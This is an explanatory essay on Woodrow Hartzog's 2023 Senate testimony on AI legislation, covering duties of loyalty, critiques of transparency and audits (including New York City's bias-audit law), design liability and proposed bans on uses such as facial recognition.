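# Woodrow Hartzog's 2023 Senate testimony on legislating artificial intelligence

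## The hearing and the privacy research behind the testimony

On September 12, 2023, Woodrow Hartzog, a professor of law at Boston University, testified before a United States Senate subcommittee on how Congress should legislate on artificial intelligence (AI). He said AI policy had so far mostly consisted of encouraging transparency, reducing bias and promoting ethical principles. He called these approaches "half measures" that were necessary but not sufficient, and dangerous if they left lawmakers thinking they had done enough. He urged Congress to go further by imposing legal duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, creating liability for harmful design, and banning some uses outright. Much of this argument came from about a decade of research on law and technology, a good part of it with Neil Richards of Washington University in St. Louis. The testimony is easiest to understand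 as an attempt to apply the lessons of privacy law to AI.

The hearing was the third in a series on AI held by the Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, with Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, as ranking member. The other two witnesses, both from industry, were Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of NVIDIA, which designs chips that AI systems run on. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), Blumenthal told them that regulation was coming and that "the only question is, how soon and what?" He hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

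Blumenthal and Hawley had already announced an outline for AI legislation on September 8, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). It is only five paragraphs long. Its main proposal is a licensing system, under which companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit them.

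The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would let both the oversight body and private plaintiffs hold AI companies liable for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other recognized harms. It would also clarify that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not cover AI. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential information about training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. To protect consumers and children, the framework also calls for "safety brakes" for high-risk uses, a right to human review, consumer control over personal data in AI systems, and strict limits on generative AI involving kids.

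The list combines two approaches. Licensing and liability would constrain companies regardless of what their users had agreed to. Disclosures to users and the promise of control over their data belong to an older tradition in American privacy law, and Hartzog and Richards had spent years arguing against relying on it.

### From consent to trust

Lawyers call that tradition notice and choice. A company discloses its practices, usually in a privacy policy, and the user consents by using the service, which makes the practices lawful. In principle this resembles the "knowing and voluntary" consent that medical researchers seek from their subjects. A month after the hearing, Hartzog (2023) answered a written question from Hawley and attached *Legislating Data Loyalty*, a 2022 article he wrote with Richards on why the resemblance fails. In practice, they wrote, the notice is a vague passage in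 the fine print, and the only choice is whether to use the service. Nobody can read all the terms they accept. Yet a company that follows the procedure has justified whatever its terms permit, so the rules serve as a "cookbook" for exploiting users.

A remark by Representative Jim Sensenbrenner shows how little choice people can have. Explaining the rollback of federal privacy rules for communications in 2017, he said, "Nobody's got to use the Internet" (quoted in Serwin, Richards and colleagues, *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, 2026).

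Hartzog (2023) also argued in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that people can click only on the options a company's design gives them, and that the company decides which options to hide and when to ask "are you sure?" A law that makes consent the test of legality therefore rewards whichever firm is best at extracting consent. Hartzog told Congress that privacy law had tried the procedural approach for twenty-five years and that it had been "a spectacular failure." The testimony's source for this verdict is a filing by Hartzog's own research group, and the argument relies more on reasoning about incentives than on any comparison of how people fared under different regimes. The reasoning is hard to fault, though, because it assumes only that people do not read the terms and that companies know it.

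Hartzog and Richards developed their alternative to consent gradually. They published *Taking Trust Seriously in Privacy Law* in 2016, followed in 2017 by *Trusting Big Data Research* and *Privacy's Trust Gap*, a review of a book on how people can hide from data collectors. By 2020 they were writing of a "relational turn" in data protection. They argued that lawmakers can regulate privacy by focusing on data, as European and Californian law mostly does, on the structure of companies and markets, or on relationships, as the law has long done with doctors and lawyers. They chose relationships because they saw the imbalance of power there, with one party that sees everything, designs the screen and has a financial reason to keep the other exposed. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), they wrote that exploiting people in this way had become "a major element of the internet's business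 model," and that the law should require those who hold people's data to be loyal to them.

The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine and Law, at Washington University in St. Louis, took these ideas to federal regulators. Richards co-directed the institute, Ryan Durrie was its associate director for policy, and Hartzog was a non-resident fellow. In November 2022 Richards, Hartzog and Jordan Francis filed comments on commercial surveillance and data security for the institute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In June 2023 the three filed again, with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The NTIA had asked for views on AI accountability and observed that governments were starting to require audits and assessments of AI systems.

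Hartzog cited that second filing for the claim that trustworthy AI requires going beyond "AI half-measures," which he would develop at length in a 2025 article. The FTC filing described how privacy law had already relied on procedure, with poor results. Together, they make the testimony's argument that if procedural rules did not restrain companies that collect data, there is little reason to expect audits and certifications alone to restrain companies that build AI.

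Hartzog testified to the Senate in a personal, academic capacity. He names Richards and Durrie on the cover of his written testimony as scholars whose research it draws on, and credits Francis in the notes as co-author of the agency comments.

### What a duty of loyalty forbids

A duty of loyalty is a legal duty not to act against the best interests of someone who has trusted you and is vulnerable to your power. In *Legislating Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards describe a breach as self-dealing within a relationship of trust, where the trusted side exploits its advantage for its own benefit at the trusting side's expense. That expense can be lost time, attention or peace of mind as well as money.

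Hartzog and Richards model the duty of loyalty on fiduciary law, which governs people who hold power over the affairs of others. Lawyers owe loyalty to their clients, for example, and directors owe it to their companies. Hartzog and Richards propose that legislators write a new duty to fit the relationship between consumers and the companies that hold their data, without claiming that technology companies are already fiduciaries. The duty would require more of a company when the people who trust it are more exposed.

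A duty of loyalty usually comes with duties of care and confidentiality, and Hartzog asked for all three in his testimony. A duty of care requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whether or not one profits from that harm. A duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing information that someone entrusted to you in a relationship.

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot and earns more the longer people talk to it. A user who lives alone mentions, over several weeks, that evenings are the worst part of the day. The company has tuned the system to lengthen sessions, and it starts sending messages at seven in the evening and answering every goodbye with another question. Sessions grow from twenty minutes to three hours. The user may well have told the chatbot things that few people know. According to the account of Hartzog and Richards's work in The Regulatory Review's *With Great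 Power Comes Great Loyalty*, people confide in online services because they relate to these services more like intimate friends than like other businesses.

Under notice and choice, the company is probably safe, because it disclosed in its terms that it would use conversations to personalize the service, and the user accepted them. It has not breached confidentiality, since it told nobody. A duty of care might help if the user stopped sleeping or fell ill, but the user would have to show that the company should have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable precautions. A duty of loyalty fits the facts more closely, because the company learned of a weakness through the user's trust and used it to earn more at the user's expense.

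At the hearing, Hawley pressed Smith about Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave a marriage. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith replied that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break the system and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. Microsoft had nothing obvious to gain from the chatbot's advice, so a duty of loyalty would add little. Whether the company should have tested the chatbot better is a question of care.

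Clicking "I agree" would not change the analysis of the companion chatbot. Hartzog calls the duties "non-negotiable" in his testimony, and he and Richards describe the effect as separating choice from consent. People can still pick the service they want, but doing so no longer means accepting the risk of harmful practices in the fine print or the business model. They keep the same protection even if they choose badly.

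A duty of loyalty may also help privacy plaintiffs show the concrete injury required to sue in federal court, which has long been an obstacle for them. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court assessed intangible injuries by looking at whether the harm bears a close relationship to one that courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. The chatbot user has no financial loss or diagnosed harm to show a judge. Hartzog and Richards answer that courts have treated disloyalty as a wrong in itself for centuries. Fiduciary law treats the betrayal as the injury, so it forbids a trusted person to exploit a conflict of interest even where the other party cannot show any further loss.

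The answer is clever, but a court might reject it. The old cases concern trustees, agents and the like, and a defendant would argue that a software company has no such relationship with its subscriber, whatever a statute calls them. Still, the analogy is closer than most that a plaintiff could draw from a breach of a procedural data rule, and Hartzog and Richards themselves think suits of that kind face uncertain odds.

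### The loyalty two-step and section 2411

"Best interests" is a general standard, like "reasonable care," and a court or agency judges afterwards whether a company met it. A bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, forbids or requires a specific act. Standards can reach conduct that no legislator foresaw, but companies cannot always tell in advance what is lawful, and those with good lawyers can argue the point for years. Bright-line rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they are also easier to design around.

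Hartzog and Richards want both a broad duty and specific rules, in a sequence they call the "loyalty two-step." Lawmakers would first bar companies from processing data or designing tools in ways that seriously conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. This broad duty would act as a backstop against new forms of betrayal. Legislators and courts would then add specific rules for the settings where companies are most tempted to betray that trust. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (2021), by Hartzog and Richards, defends this design against the charge that loyalty is hopelessly vague. It proposes specific rules for five contexts: collecting data, personalizing services, gatekeeping (who else can access the data), influencing people, and mediating people's interactions with one another. Strictness would vary even within one field. Hartzog told Hawley that health care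 rules should be tight where companies use personal health data for marketing or persuasion, and looser where researchers use it for biomedical work in the public interest.

The chatbot example shows why the second step matters. Under the general duty alone, a judge would have to decide whether three hours of conversation exploited the user or comforted them, and the user might insist that it was the best part of their day. A specific rule against using signs of loneliness to prolong sessions would spare the judge that decision, though someone would still have to write the rule and define a sign of loneliness.

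Hartzog, Richards and Durrie recommended language already before Congress for the general duty. Section 2411 of the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, a bipartisan bill on online platforms, would prohibit a covered company from handling personal data, or designing its technology, in any manner that "substantially conflicts with the best interests" of a person. The conflict must concern the person's data or their experience on a platform the company owns or controls.

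This wording covers design as well as data, so it could apply to how the chatbot is tuned even if no information ever left the company. It does not require proof of financial or physical harm. It also does not require proof that the company profited, which makes it broader than the ban on self-dealing that Hartzog and Richards put at the center of loyalty. How it applies depends almost entirely on the meaning of "substantially" and "best interests," and on whether a given AI product counts as a platform.

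Other bills had used the term "duty of loyalty" for weaker rules. The Data Care Act of 2019 would have prohibited a provider from using identifying data to benefit itself to a user's detriment, but only where the use would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. A chatbot that occupies a user for three hours a night might well be legal under that test. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, from the same year, used "duty of loyalty" as the heading for a ban on deceptive and harmful data practices and on violations of the act itself. A legislator's support for a duty of loyalty therefore leaves open what the law would prohibit. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) addressed this drafting problem by building on existing rules and bipartisan proposals.

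### Can a company be loyal to shareholders and users at once?

*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), the best-known attack on these ideas, was published four years before the hearing. It was written by Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a professor at Columbia Law School. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries" with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Khan and Pozen doubted that his proposal was an adequate response to the problems of the platforms.

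Khan and Pozen's central objection is that Balkin's model would divide directors' loyalty between users and shareholders. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including about 68 percent of the Fortune 500 in 2022, and under Delaware law directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a product change would benefit users but reduce advertising revenue, directors would have to choose whose interests to put first. Khan and Pozen concluded, in a passage quoted in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, that the model could cure at most a small fraction of the platforms' problems, and would do so "only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders," by undermining basic principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also feared that talk of loyalty would make people complacent about the platforms' structural power and lead them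 to give up too soon on stronger public regulation.

Hartzog and Richards accept that the conflict exists, and their proposal aims to remove it. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* they write that loyalty rules would prevent self-dealing and push companies to profit from services that people value. They cite Senator Brian Schatz's view that good businesses already know loyalty pays in the long run, but they do not rely on it heavily because they think pressure for quarterly profits tempts companies to cheat wherever the law allows.

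The legal half of the objection has lost some force. Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, argued that Khan and Pozen significantly overstate the threat from corporate and fiduciary law. Serwin and colleagues, including Richards and Hartzog, think this partly answers the critique. They add that Delaware law already expects directors to oversee the central legal risks of the business. If Congress gave users a right to loyalty, violating it would become one of those risks, and directors would have to respect users' rights out of loyalty to the company. They acknowledge that the existing duty runs to the corporation, not to users, and that no court has expressly applied it to the use and protection of data. Delaware judges dismissed shareholder suits over data breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds, although they described cybersecurity as a matter for boards to consider.

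The shareholder argument is weak against a statute because it would apply equally to pollution limits and minimum wages, which also cost shareholders money and which directors obey. The practical worry is harder to dismiss, since a company whose revenue depends on attention will interpret "best interests" in its own favor, and a regulator would have to contest that interpretation one design at a time. Hartzog and Richards have not said how much of the advertising business could continue under their general duty. They name targeted advertising, manipulative interfaces and measures of engagement as subjects for specific rules, and say that such rules could make some abusive business models obsolete "overnight," but they leave others to decide where a substantial conflict begins.

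Khan and Pozen's emphasis on structural power also has a gap. Smaller platforms, or platforms funded by subscriptions instead of advertising, can exploit a lonely user as effectively as dominant platforms can. Remedies aimed at market share would therefore leave companion chatbots largely unchanged.

A duty of loyalty depends on a relationship, and many people affected by AI systems have none with the developer, a problem that was less visible with social media. A writer whose pages a company scraped for training data never entrusted anything to that company, and a job applicant whose résumé an employer fed into a screening tool never entrusted anything to the tool's developer. Hartzog and Richards suggest a partial fix, in which contracts would bind each later recipient of the data to the same duty, but this works only if the first recipient was trusted with the data. Everyone else would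 have to rely on the rules in Hartzog's testimony that do not depend on trust, namely the bans on particular uses and the liability for harmful design.

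## The case against half measures

To make the case for new duties or bans, Hartzog argued that the tools already on offer were not enough. His written testimony addressed transparency, bias mitigation, ethical principles and individual control. His spoken statement left out individual control.

### The four half measures

Hartzog accepts that people have a right to know on what basis an AI system makes decisions about them. But a loan applicant may learn that an algorithm scored the application and still have no way to correct the score, appeal against it or find a lender that works differently.

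Here he relies on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose article *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of transparency. The most important is that seeing inside a system does not always bring the power to govern it. As Hartzog summarizes the point, disclosure produces change only if somebody can understand and use the information and the decision-makers are vulnerable to public exposure. Ananny and Crawford also observe that a company can release so much material that the damaging parts are hard to find, and that disclosure leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. With machine learning, even the people who built a system may be unable to explain it.

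Hartzog agrees that AI systems are often biased against marginalized groups and that developers should fix them. His first objection is that people disagree about what fairness means. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women would do it well. A tool that picks those 90 people makes no mistakes, but it selects men at a higher rate. A tool that selects both groups at the same rate must reject some qualified men or accept some unqualified women. Each tool is fair by one reasonable definition and unfair by the other, and the choice is harder if the employer's idea of good work is biased. Hartzog wants lawmakers to choose, because companies left to define fairness will pick the definition that suits them.

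His second objection is that people working on bias tend to skip the question of whether a system should exist. "Accurate AI systems are, if anything, more dangerous," he wrote, because powerful people find them more attractive. This is persuasive for surveillance, where many people object to the use itself and more buyers will want a more reliable system. It is less persuasive for a program that checks photographs for skin cancer. If the program works badly on dark skin, fixing it helps patients and gives nobody much new power over them.

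A simpler problem with ethical principles is that usually nobody can enforce them. Hartzog argues that companies readily renounce practices that were never part of their business but tend to say nothing about the dubious tools that could make them money. He cites press reports alleging that IBM and Google worked on surveillance and censorship projects despite their public commitments to AI ethics, and another report that technology companies were laying off their ethicists. Principles can also delay legislation, because a company with an ethics board appears to be dealing with the matter already.

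NVIDIA, for example, announced on the day of the hearing that it was endorsing the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith said he hoped to look back after retirement on a company that had turned down sales to prevent abuses of people's rights. He may well have meant it, but outsiders cannot easily check which sales a company refused, and a principle gives them no remedy if the company abandons it.

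Hartzog objects to individual control for the same reason he objects to notice and choice, a similar approach in which companies also design the options. He adds that millions of separate choices may not produce a good result for society even when each person chooses freely. For example, someone who uploads a group photograph to an AI service makes a decision for everyone in it. He is also skeptical of giving artists and others ownership of what AI systems produce from their work. Ownership may compensate some of them, but only where they can identify the infringement and transferring ownership would remedy it.

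All four criticisms claim that companies can follow procedures without changing their products. Suppose a law requires a company to assess the risks of a product before launch. The company can write the assessment, or pay a consultant to write it, and then launch the product unchanged. A regulator can confirm that the assessment exists much more easily than it can confirm that the product is safe, and the company can produce the assessment whenever somebody complains. Hartzog calls this "managerial box-checking" and cites Ari Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), a book on privacy and corporate power. He argues that the procedures entrench business models based on surveillance.

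Few people would say that an audit alone prevents harm. Hartzog's bolder claim is that half measures can do damage by giving lawmakers "a false sense of security" and persuading the public that there is little to worry about. He gives examples of companies that used ethics as a shield, but no case in which the option of a weaker law kept a legislature from passing a stronger one.

### Senator Hirono's question

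Nobody at the hearing defended half measures. Smith adopted the phrase in his opening statement, before Hartzog had spoken, and immediately urged the senators to go forward with their framework. But Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said that AI could be used in any endeavor and that many of those endeavors already had their own regulators, so when witnesses warned against half measures, "I'm not sure what that means."

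Smith replied that somebody would have to define full and half measures, "but I bet we can all agree that half measures are not good enough." That was easy to agree with because the term had no settled definition. A company could oppose half measures and still support almost any bill. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Hirono then moves on to the disinformation that followed the Maui wildfires, without an answer from Hartzog.

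Hartzog answered Hirono's question later, when Blumenthal asked whether Congress should ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require labels on it. He said he worried about disclosure alone. A half measure is necessary but not sufficient, he said, and risks creating the illusion that lawmakers have done enough. The pivotal point, he said, was that it does not really "disrupt the business model and the financial incentives" behind the problem. The written testimony defines half measures by the first two features, but the third is more useful because almost any single rule is insufficient for something.

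Even so, the test is imperfect, because some rules work without changing financial incentives. Smith compared the safety brake he wanted on AI that controls a power grid to the circuit breakers in every house. Circuit breakers prevent fires without changing the electricity company's business model.

The test also works poorly for the subject Blumenthal had raised. A foreign government that circulates a fake video of a candidate is not doing it for revenue. Hartzog responded that surveillance-based advertising helps such lies spread. That is a reason to regulate the platforms, but regulating them would do little about the people making the videos.

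Another problem is that any rule with a penalty changes incentives somewhat, and how much depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. A disclosure rule with heavy fines and frequent inspections could cost a company more than a duty of loyalty that nobody enforces. The test therefore works better when applied to a particular proposal, by asking whether the harmful practice would still be profitable if a company complied fully.

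### New York City's bias audits

One can ask that question about a law already in force, New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. It took effect in July 2023, two months before Hartzog testified, and combines three of the four half measures he described. An employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it is using the tool.

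The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In the earlier example, where the tool chose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the auditor would divide the women's rate by the men's and report an "impact ratio" of 0.8. Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination apply. Candidates who receive a notice may ask for a different process, but the employer does not have to provide one unless another law requires it.

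Lucas Wright and colleagues studied the law's first months in *Null Compliance* (2024). In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the required documents as job seekers might, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

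These figures do not mean that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The law may apply to only one of two employers using identical software. Each employer judges for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot check, so nobody can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

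Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A published audit showing a low ratio could help plaintiffs or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for related research said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published results may therefore look better than the full set of audits, though Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

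In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger set, all 116 bias audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unfavorable results. But 83 percent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and the missing data could change the results considerably. If all the unidentified applicants in an audit belonged to a single group, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues consider this unlikely. When they assumed that the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the share was 28 percent.

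Some of the audits had little connection with real hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. It also allows "test data" when there is too little real data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Yet one vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," and early news reports said the law made companies prove that their software was not racist or sexist. This is good evidence for Hartzog's argument about false reassurance, at least for the public.

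The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective." The agency had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

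Local Law 144 is a weak form of disclosure, however, so its record does not show that every disclosure rule would fail. A ban or a duty of loyalty would also accomplish little if the employer decided whether it applied and the hotline lost the complaints. Researchers have proposed both procedural and substantive remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format for audits. Wright and colleagues would define covered tools by what they do rather than by how an employer says it uses them. They also suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, which would be a substantive limit of the kind Hartzog favors.

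The studies also do not show whether discrimination in hiring went up or down, and Wright and colleagues say the law makes this impossible to know. They report that one company stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply, and they think the law's most likely benefit is that it forces employers to consider whether they need such tools. If that happened widely, a procedural rule would have changed business practice without a ban.

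The city may yet provide a fairer test. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. This also complicates the bolder part of Hartzog's claim, because the failed half measure did not leave everyone in government satisfied that they had done enough. It was followed by an official investigation and, within a year, by a stronger enforcement agency.

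### When publicity worked

The best-known evidence in favor of disclosure comes from a study that Hartzog himself cites on bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 20.8 to 34.7 percent of the time and of lighter-skinned men less than 1 percent of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results and named the companies.

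Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

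The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that naming the companies mattered. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so nobody knows whether those two were improving as well, and the three named companies could have tuned their programs to a test they knew about. IBM's program still misclassified about 17 percent of the darker-skinned women. Even so, the improvements were large and fast, and no law required them.

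*Gender Shades* had less legal force behind it than Local Law 144 but seems to have achieved more, largely because of who controlled the disclosure. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies, designed the test and published the results whether or not the companies liked them. In New York, the employer decides whether the law covers it, chooses and pays the auditor, and posts the summary somewhere on its own website. Microsoft and IBM were vulnerable to public exposure, as Ananny and Crawford say decision-makers must be, in a way that most employers in the city were not.

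The companies also had little reason to resist. Fixing the bias helped the women their software had failed, and it gave the companies a more accurate product to sell. By Hartzog's test, the publicity was a half measure because it left the business of selling facial analysis intact and may have made the software more attractive to customers. People who objected to the error rate got much of what they wanted, though those who think companies should not sell such software at all had little reason to welcome a better version.

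Publicity is much less promising when the harmful practice is itself the source of the profit. If the maker of the companion chatbot had to publish the average length of its users' conversations, a figure of three hours a night might alarm some parents, but investors would probably see it as good news.

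## What Hartzog asked Congress to do, and how senators tested it

Blumenthal had read the written testimony before the hearing and told Hartzog that the senators looked forward to hearing "the full measures" he recommended. Hartzog asked Congress to hold companies accountable for how they design AI systems, to limit abuses of power, and to stop assuming that every AI system has to exist. Over the next two hours, the senators and the industry witnesses challenged some of these ideas in detail and did not discuss others.

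### Liability for design

Hartzog rejects the common claim that there are no bad AI systems, only bad users, because every design makes some tasks easier and others harder. Facial recognition makes people easier to watch, which gives power to the watcher. Generative AI makes some kinds of work cheaper, which benefits those who no longer have to pay for that work. He argued that if a company's design choices help cause harm, the law should hold the company responsible as well as the user.

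He pointed to two existing legal theories. Under the product liability theory of defective design, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by an unreasonably dangerous design. In many states, the injured person must show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it. The means and instrumentalities theory, from consumer protection law, makes a firm liable for supplying tools that others use to deceive or harm consumers. The theory dates back to at least 1922, when the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against Winsted Hosiery, which sold shopkeepers underwear labeled as wool that could contain as little as 10 percent wool. The shopkeepers knew what they were buying but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shopkeepers the means to mislead customers.

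Klobuchar described a case that shows how the two theories differ. Someone she knew had a child deployed with the Marines, and a caller with a fake voice asked the family to send money to Texas. Suppose the caller used a commercial service that clones any voice from a short recording, and the family paid. In a defective design suit, the family would argue that the developer should have foreseen this kind of fraud. The developer could have required each speaker to read a random sentence aloud before cloning the voice, which would stop a scammer who had only a video clip. But product liability generally covers injury to people and property, so a family that had lost only money would probably fail.

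The means and instrumentalities doctrine fits the loss better, since consumer protection law routinely deals with people cheated out of money. But only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so the family could not sue under it. The developer would also point to its honest customers, such as patients who are losing their speech. Unlike a false label, a voice cloner is deceptive only when someone misuses it, so the FTC would need to show that the company knew about the fraud or made it unreasonably easy.

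To counter deepfakes, Dally proposed that cameras and recorders sign authentic recordings and that AI companies mark synthetic ones. These measures would help a newsroom more than a parent who gets a deepfake phone call.

When Klobuchar asked whether Congress should focus on the inputs and design of generative AI or on its outputs and capabilities, Hartzog said both, and added that lawmakers had neglected design. Dally later told Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia that governments can effectively regulate only the use and deployment of a model, because people who cannot create one in the United States will create it elsewhere. This is a serious objection to rules about training, but it matters less for liability, because a company that sells voice cloning to Americans has customers and usually assets within reach of an American court.

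A bigger limitation is that liability applies only after the harm. Hawley made a similar complaint about Microsoft, which he said let children as young as 13 use Bing Chat. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Smith replied that one layer of software detects questions about subjects such as suicide or bombs and another stops the chatbot from answering them. Hawley wanted a minimum age of 18. Smith would not commit to it because he did not want to deprive an eighth grader of help with algebra. He also said Microsoft could fix faults "in hours and days." Hawley answered that he did not want children to be the company's "guinea pig." The prospect of paying damages might make a company test more carefully before launch, but preventing experiments on children requires a rule that applies before any harm occurs.

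### Changing what the FTC can prohibit

Hartzog relied mainly on duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to limit abuses of power. Hawley later asked in writing how to ensure that companies developing large language models do not exploit users' data. This was the only question in the written answers that Hartzog, Richards and Durrie filed on October 13. The letter, from the Cordell Institute (2023), describes the models as "hungry, leaky, sneaky, and exclusory," meaning that they need vast amounts of data, fail to keep it secure, gather and use it in underhand ways, and produce results that shut people out. It recommends a duty of loyalty as the remedy.

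That addresses Hawley's question about users better than it addresses the letter's complaint that companies take whatever they find on the web. For people who never used the product, Hartzog separately proposes in his written testimony that Congress prohibit most secondary uses of personal data and most disclosures to third parties, and require companies to protect data against scraping.

Hartzog also wanted Congress to change Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Hartzog asked Congress to remove the weighing of costs and benefits, which he said "fails to properly elevate human values and wellbeing." He also asked it to ban "abusive" practices and give the FTC more staff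 and money.

*Legislating Data Loyalty* suggests a definition of abuse adapted from the powers of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A company would break the law if it materially interfered with people's ability to understand a product or the terms covering data. It would also break the law by taking unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, their inability to protect their own interests, or their reasonable reliance on its promise to act for them.

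In an unfairness case over the companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking for three hours a night, the company would argue that the user could close the app at any time and that the pleasure of the conversations outweighed the lost sleep. In an abuse case, the FTC would ask whether the company had taken unreasonable advantage of loneliness that made it hard for the user to resist. The FTC would not have to put a value on the pleasure, although somebody would still have to decide what was unreasonable.

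The case against dropping the cost-benefit test comes partly from the FTC's history. In the 1970s the agency defined unfairness more loosely and considered whether a practice was immoral or offended public policy. In 1978 its staff proposed banning television advertising aimed at young children. The *Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny," and Congress curbed its powers. The FTC adopted the basis of the present test in 1980, and Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1994. Without the test, commissioners could prohibit a practice that leaves most consumers better off, and the rules could change substantially when new commissioners took over.

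Hartzog is right that convenience is easier to price than privacy, so a cost-benefit test can undercount the harm. But he did not say how the FTC should decide hard cases without one. Congress could keep the test and tell the agency to count lost privacy and manipulation as injuries. That would address much of his complaint with less risk, but no senator asked him about it.

### The bans and the genie

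The written testimony listed six practices for Congress to prohibit:

- software that tries to read people's emotions
- "unconstrained" facial recognition
- predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- identifying people from a distance in social spaces by their faces or other biometric data
- social scoring, which rates people on their behavior or personal traits
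- "fully automated" hiring and firing

At the hearing Hartzog named only four. He left out automated hiring and firing, and he replaced the two items on faces and biometrics with "biometric surveillance in public spaces." When Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how to prevent the kind of surveillance China uses on Uyghurs and Iran uses on women, he went further and said lawmakers should prohibit facial recognition outright.

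These differences would matter in drafting a bill. A ban on "unconstrained" facial recognition would presumably still allow people to unlock their phones with their faces, which an outright ban would prohibit. An employer could also easily avoid a rule against "fully automated" hiring by having a manager click to approve each of the software's decisions. Employers could avoid New York City's audit law in much the same way.

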